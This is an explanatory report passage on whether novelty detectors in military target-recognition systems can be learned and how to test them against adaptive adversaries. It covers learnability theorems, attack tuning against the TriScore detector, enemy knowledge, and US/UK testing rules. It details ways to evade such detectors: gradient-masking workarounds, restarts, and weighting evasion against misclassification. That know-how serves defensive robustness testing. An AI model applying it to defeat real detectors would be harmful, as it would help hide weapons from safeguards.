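A second line of theory leaves out attacks and concerns whether a network can learn from familiar data alone to recognise when an object is unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on this problem. It defines the task as learnable if some training algorithm approaches the best result its networks can achieve as the number of familiar examples grows, at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

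If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar targets is possible, no useful type of network can learn the detection task. The difficulty is that the two can look the same. Suppose that 10% of truck images show only a cab behind a wall, and that launchers always appear this way too. A detector can either flag all such images as unfamiliar or accept them all as trucks. If launchers make up 1% of vehicles, flagging misclassifies 9.9% of vehicles and accepting misclassifies 1%. If launchers make up half, the figures are 5% and 50%. The training images contain only trucks, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule is better.

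Fang and colleagues proved that removing the overlap isn't enough to guarantee that learning is possible. The training images are the same whichever unfamiliar objects appear later, so the network must learn to flag everything outside the familiar group, and it must be able to do this for any familiar group. A network of limited capacity can't represent every possible way of dividing an unlimited number of images into two groups. Fang and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of network can divide in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible for ordinary classification, but not for this task.

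This theorem does not formally apply to digital images, because only finitely many are possible, but that is little help in practice. Fang and colleagues showed that the network would then need enough capacity to represent almost any way of dividing those images into groups, and there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images at CIFAR size alone.

The result is more hopeful when engineers narrow the problem. With a fixed number of possible familiar data sets, the task is learnable exactly when one network can come close to the best result on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD)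 Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition called non-uniform learnability, which in learning theory usually means that the number of examples needed may differ from case to case. An army might then collect enough images for its flag to work without being able to tell in advance how many it needs.

These theorems treat unfamiliar objects as random samples, not as the work of an adversary. A disguise that makes launchers look exactly like some real trucks can still create the overlap that makes learning impossible. If the launch tube or the outline remains visible, there may be no overlap, and neither Tramèr's theorem nor those of Fang and colleagues rules out a flag that catches the launcher. An army could make the task easier by fixing the sensor and viewing height and by limiting the flag to vehicles whose shapes differ visibly from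 the known ones.

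## Testing a novelty flag against an adaptive adversary

Even if an army limits its flag to one sensor, one viewing height and vehicles with distinctive shapes, it still has to test whether the flag works against an enemy. It could take a launcher that the recogniser has never seen, have a test team disguise it, and count how often the flag fails to trigger. If the flag catches every disguise, it may be sound, or the team may have searched badly for one that would defeat it, so the team also has to show that its search was good.

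### Choosing what to attack

A test plan first defines what the attacker knows, what they can change and what counts as success. For a launcher, the plan might assume that the attacker has full access to the network, can apply paint of any colour anywhere on the vehicle, and succeeds whenever the flag is not raised. A flag that withstands this attacker should also withstand one with less access or fewer paints, but a good result against a weaker attacker doesn't show how the flag would perform against this one.

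The team then tries to minimise the complete novelty score, including any defence, that the fielded system compares with its threshold. If the system combines scores from many noisy copies, as ROSS does, the team attacks the combined score. *Learning to Verify* (2026) likewise advises testers to attack each detector directly, check that the changes stay within the limit, and report how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise a detector may seem robust only because the attack was weak.

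The test should start with images of unfamiliar objects that the flag catches when the images are unaltered. If the flag misses some unaltered images, the team should report them separately, because no attack caused those failures.

Some systems include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding or image compression. An attack that follows gradients will stall there, even though the flag may be as weak as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. The team can get around it by choosing a direction with a smooth approximation of that step and computing the score with the real one.

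Mistakes with units can also weaken an attack. Networks usually rescale pixel values before processing them. If the software divides each value by 0.25, a limit of 8/255 on the rescaled values allows a change of only 2/255 in the original image. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, converts its limits to avoid this error. It also uses the same images and random starting points for every detector version, so that chance differences in them don't skew the comparison.

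### Searching hard enough

A search with too few steps may stop before it finds a change that works. In Borji's attack on CIFAR-10 images, success rose from 87.5% with five steps to 100% with ten or more. Harder problems may need hundreds of steps.

A search can also get stuck, so the team should repeat it from different random starting points. If each start has a 10% chance of finding a successful disguise, twenty independent starts have an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The team should count the launcher as hidden if any start succeeds, because the crew needs only one successful disguise.

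If the score is random, as with dropout or added noise, the team has to average the gradient over many random draws at each step, because a change tuned to one draw may fail on the next. The team then tests the finished design on new draws and reports how often the flag fails to trigger. Reporting only the luckiest draw would exaggerate the attack's success. If a random flag misses an undisguised launcher 5% of the time, there is a 92% chance of at least one miss in 50 draws.

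The team can check the search by increasing the attacker's budget. If the measured success rate falls as the budget grows, as it did in the single-step attack on ensembles, the search has failed. The team can repair it by starting the larger search from the result of the smaller one. With no limit on the budget, the success rate should be at least the rate at which the flag accepts familiar images, since the attacker could replace the launcher with a real truck.

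The team should also try attacks that don't use gradients. If random noise or repeated queries lower the score further than gradient descent does, gradient masking is a likely explanation.

The number of vehicles tested also matters. If a flag catches all 100 disguised launchers in a test, the team can be 95% confident that the same attack would hide fewer than 3% of similar ones. With 20 launchers, the limit is 14%. These figures assume independent examples, so 100 photographs of one launcher in one field don't count as 100 examples.

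The team can do most of this testing digitally. An attacker who controls every pixel of the vehicle in one image has more freedom than a crew whose paint must work from many angles. If a thorough digital attack fails, even with changes as large as paint can produce, paint will probably fail too. If the digital attack succeeds, the team still has to print the pattern and film it, because printing and distance sometimes remove the effect.

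### How one setting can hide a failure

An attacker who has to fool a classifier and evade a detector at the same time must decide how much weight to give each goal. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) measured how much that choice matters.

TriScore is a novelty score that engineers can add to a trained classifier. It combines the overall size of the logits, adjusted for each class's average, with two measures of stability. One estimates how easily the top class could lose its lead. The other measures how much the prediction changes when the software mirrors or crops the image. TriScore gives the most weight to whichever signal is most unusual for a given image.

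Gursoy and Mansard first tested TriScore against ten attacks designed only to make the classifier wrong. Its average AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones was modest, between 62% and 72% on four networks, but it was higher than the averages of all 15 rival scores on every network.

They then attacked TriScore itself, with full access to the network and the score. At each of 40 steps, the attack moved every pixel in the direction

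sign(ĝ_class − λ ĝ_score)

where ĝ_class is the gradient that makes the correct label less likely, ĝ_score is the gradient of TriScore, and λ is the weight on evasion. Both gradients have a length of 1. The budget was 4/255. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave a wrong label and TriScore stayed below a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, for 2,000 images per network.

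| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |

On Swin-T, an attack that takes TriScore into account succeeded on 99.3% of images with a weight of 0.5, but on only 21.6% with a weight of 4. An attack that ignores TriScore succeeded on 16.3%. A tester who tried only a weight of 4 could therefore have concluded that TriScore was sound and that knowing about it hardly helps an attacker.

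On the other three networks, the attack did worse with a weight of 4 on evasion than with no weight at all. This suggests the attack was poorly tuned, because an attacker who knows about a detector can always choose to ignore it. The evasion goal probably overwhelmed the goal of causing misclassification, so the images passed TriScore as normal but kept their correct labels.

The right weight also depends on how the tester writes the attack. Borji's attack on a distance score worked with a weight of 0.001 but mostly failed with a weight of 1. In the TriScore test, an attack with a weight of 1 still worked on 71% to 97% of images. Gursoy and Mansard had scaled both gradients to the same length, which makes the weights easier to choose. Without this scaling, a tester should try weights across several orders of magnitude.

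The TriScore formula itself contains a gradient, so attacking it exactly would have required second derivatives. Gursoy and Mansard instead recalculated that gradient at every step but treated it as a constant when choosing the step's direction. They first checked that their version of the score reproduced the real one's results on clean images. They ran each attack once, without restarts, so the best rates in the table are lower bounds on what the attack could achieve. The altered images also got past five other scores at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted them. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who takes it into account.

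All of these attacks started from familiar photographs. Gursoy and Mansard also tested TriScore on unfamiliar photographs, but they didn't alter them, so the results don't directly measure uncertainty suppression. The attacker in the table had to change a correct label, but a launcher has no correct label to change. If the launcher's crew will accept any label, they can ignore the classifier and minimise the score alone, so the high weights that failed in this test might work well. If they need a particular label, such as "truck", the attack has two goals again, and testers still have to try many weights.

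Fooling the model and evading the detector are sometimes conflicting goals. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tested models that process graphs, which are data about items and the links between them. On one model, trying to evade the detector cut the attack's success rate from 37% to 1%, and the detector's AUROC was still 74%. Testers can distinguish a real conflict from a poorly chosen weighting of the two goals only by trying a range of weights and reporting both evasion and success at each.

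### What an enemy could know

A munition that lands without exploding can give an enemy the whole recogniser, including the network's weights and the threshold, so an army can't assume these will stay secret. Encryption may only delay the enemy. States also look for this kind of information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders US intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the country, and other governments probably do the same.

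An army could retrain its recogniser after an enemy captures one of its munitions. Disguises designed against the captured version would then have to work against the new one too. Testers can measure whether they do by designing disguises against one version and trying them on the next. If the disguises still work, retraining has added little protection.

An enemy that hasn't captured the recogniser's hardware can still train substitute models. It has unlimited access to its own vehicles, and the study of synthetic-to-measured transfer showed that simulated radar images can be enough to build attacks. To test for this, an army could give a separate team only public information and images of the vehicles, let it train several substitutes, and try the resulting disguises on the real recogniser.

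An enemy with neither option can still watch which targets the weapons engage. Maurin's fake radio call used a similar method on people. The Ukrainian command post didn't know who held a trench. When soldiers came out to check it, the command post learned that Russian forces held the trench and were listening to the radio.

An army could study a recogniser in the same way by exposing vehicles with different paint and recording which ones drones attack. However, it would learn only whether each vehicle was attacked, not why. A drone may pass over a launcher because the detector missed it, the recogniser labelled it a harmless truck, the flag referred it to an operator who decided against a strike, or the drone had another task.

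Suppose drones attack 60% of vehicles with one pattern and 30% of those with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the army would need to expose about 40 vehicles with each pattern. Each digital attack on the content-moderation service took about 3,000 queries. Observing drone strikes is therefore practical for choosing between a few designs but not for optimising a pattern in detail. Losing a decoy costs less than losing a launcher, and a strike on a decoy is clearer evidence that the design worked.

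Testers should report a separate result for each kind of attacker. If a flag catches 85% of launchers disguised by a team that could only observe the system, but only 10% of those disguised by a team with access to the model's weights, an enemy who recovers the weights from one captured munition could make the flag nearly useless.

### What operators would notice

Operators might hope to recognise an attack from a change in the number of flags. Suppose a system examines 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. If an attack cuts its detection rate for unfamiliar objects from 90% to 20% without changing the number of false flags, the total number of flags falls from 67 to 53.

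| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects flagged | 18 | 4 |
| Familiar objects flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Total flags | 67 | 53 |
| Unfamiliar objects accepted | 2 | 16 |

Eight times as many unfamiliar objects go unflagged, but the total number of flags falls by only a fifth. If each contact has a 2% chance of being unfamiliar, about 4% of batches without an attack would have 53 or fewer flags by chance. A drop in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3.6%, perhaps because of clearer weather, would lower the total by the same amount as the attack.

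The share of justified flags changes more, from 27% to 8%. Operators can use this figure only if they identify the flagged objects correctly, which may be difficult with radar images. The share would also fall if the enemy used fewer unfamiliar vehicles.

Checking contacts that the system accepted is more informative. A random sample of 50 has a 10% chance of including at least one unfamiliar object before the attack and a 58% chance during it, though operators would still have to recognise the object. An army could also test the system with its own disguised vehicles, whose identity it knows, but these tests would reveal only weaknesses to disguises like its own.

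### Military rules and programmes

Directive 3000.09 comes close to requiring an adaptive test, because paint that suppresses an uncertainty score would fit its description of an adaptive adversary's countermeasures. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already listed spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of failure. But NOTUS reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI, and the directive's 2023 text does not call for tests that attack uncertainty scores.

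It is unclear whether that text is still in force. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, but no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also requires an annual review.

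Some lawmakers worry that the revision will weaken testing. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego released a letter warning against shortening the time for testing and evaluation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

NSPM-11 also gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and ordered them to plan a test range. The White House memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A disguised launcher would be a fair test of robustness in this sense, but the memorandum doesn't mention uncertainty estimates, and the testing methods may be classified. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has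 disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests already include adaptive attacks.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which supported defences and public tools for testing them, including MITRE's *APRICOT* photographs of printed patterns. A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks military AI under realistic operating conditions, which is closer to the test a novelty flag needs. In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 sets requirements for dependable AI, including how the armed forces should test it.

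None of these rules or programmes appears to ask publicly for tests that attack the system's uncertainty estimate. A buyer could still require them in a contract. The supplier would have to report what share of unfamiliar targets the system accepts, at the threshold it will use in the field, when an attacker who has the model's weights minimises the complete novelty score. The supplier would also have to show how that share changes with the perturbation budget and the number of steps and restarts.
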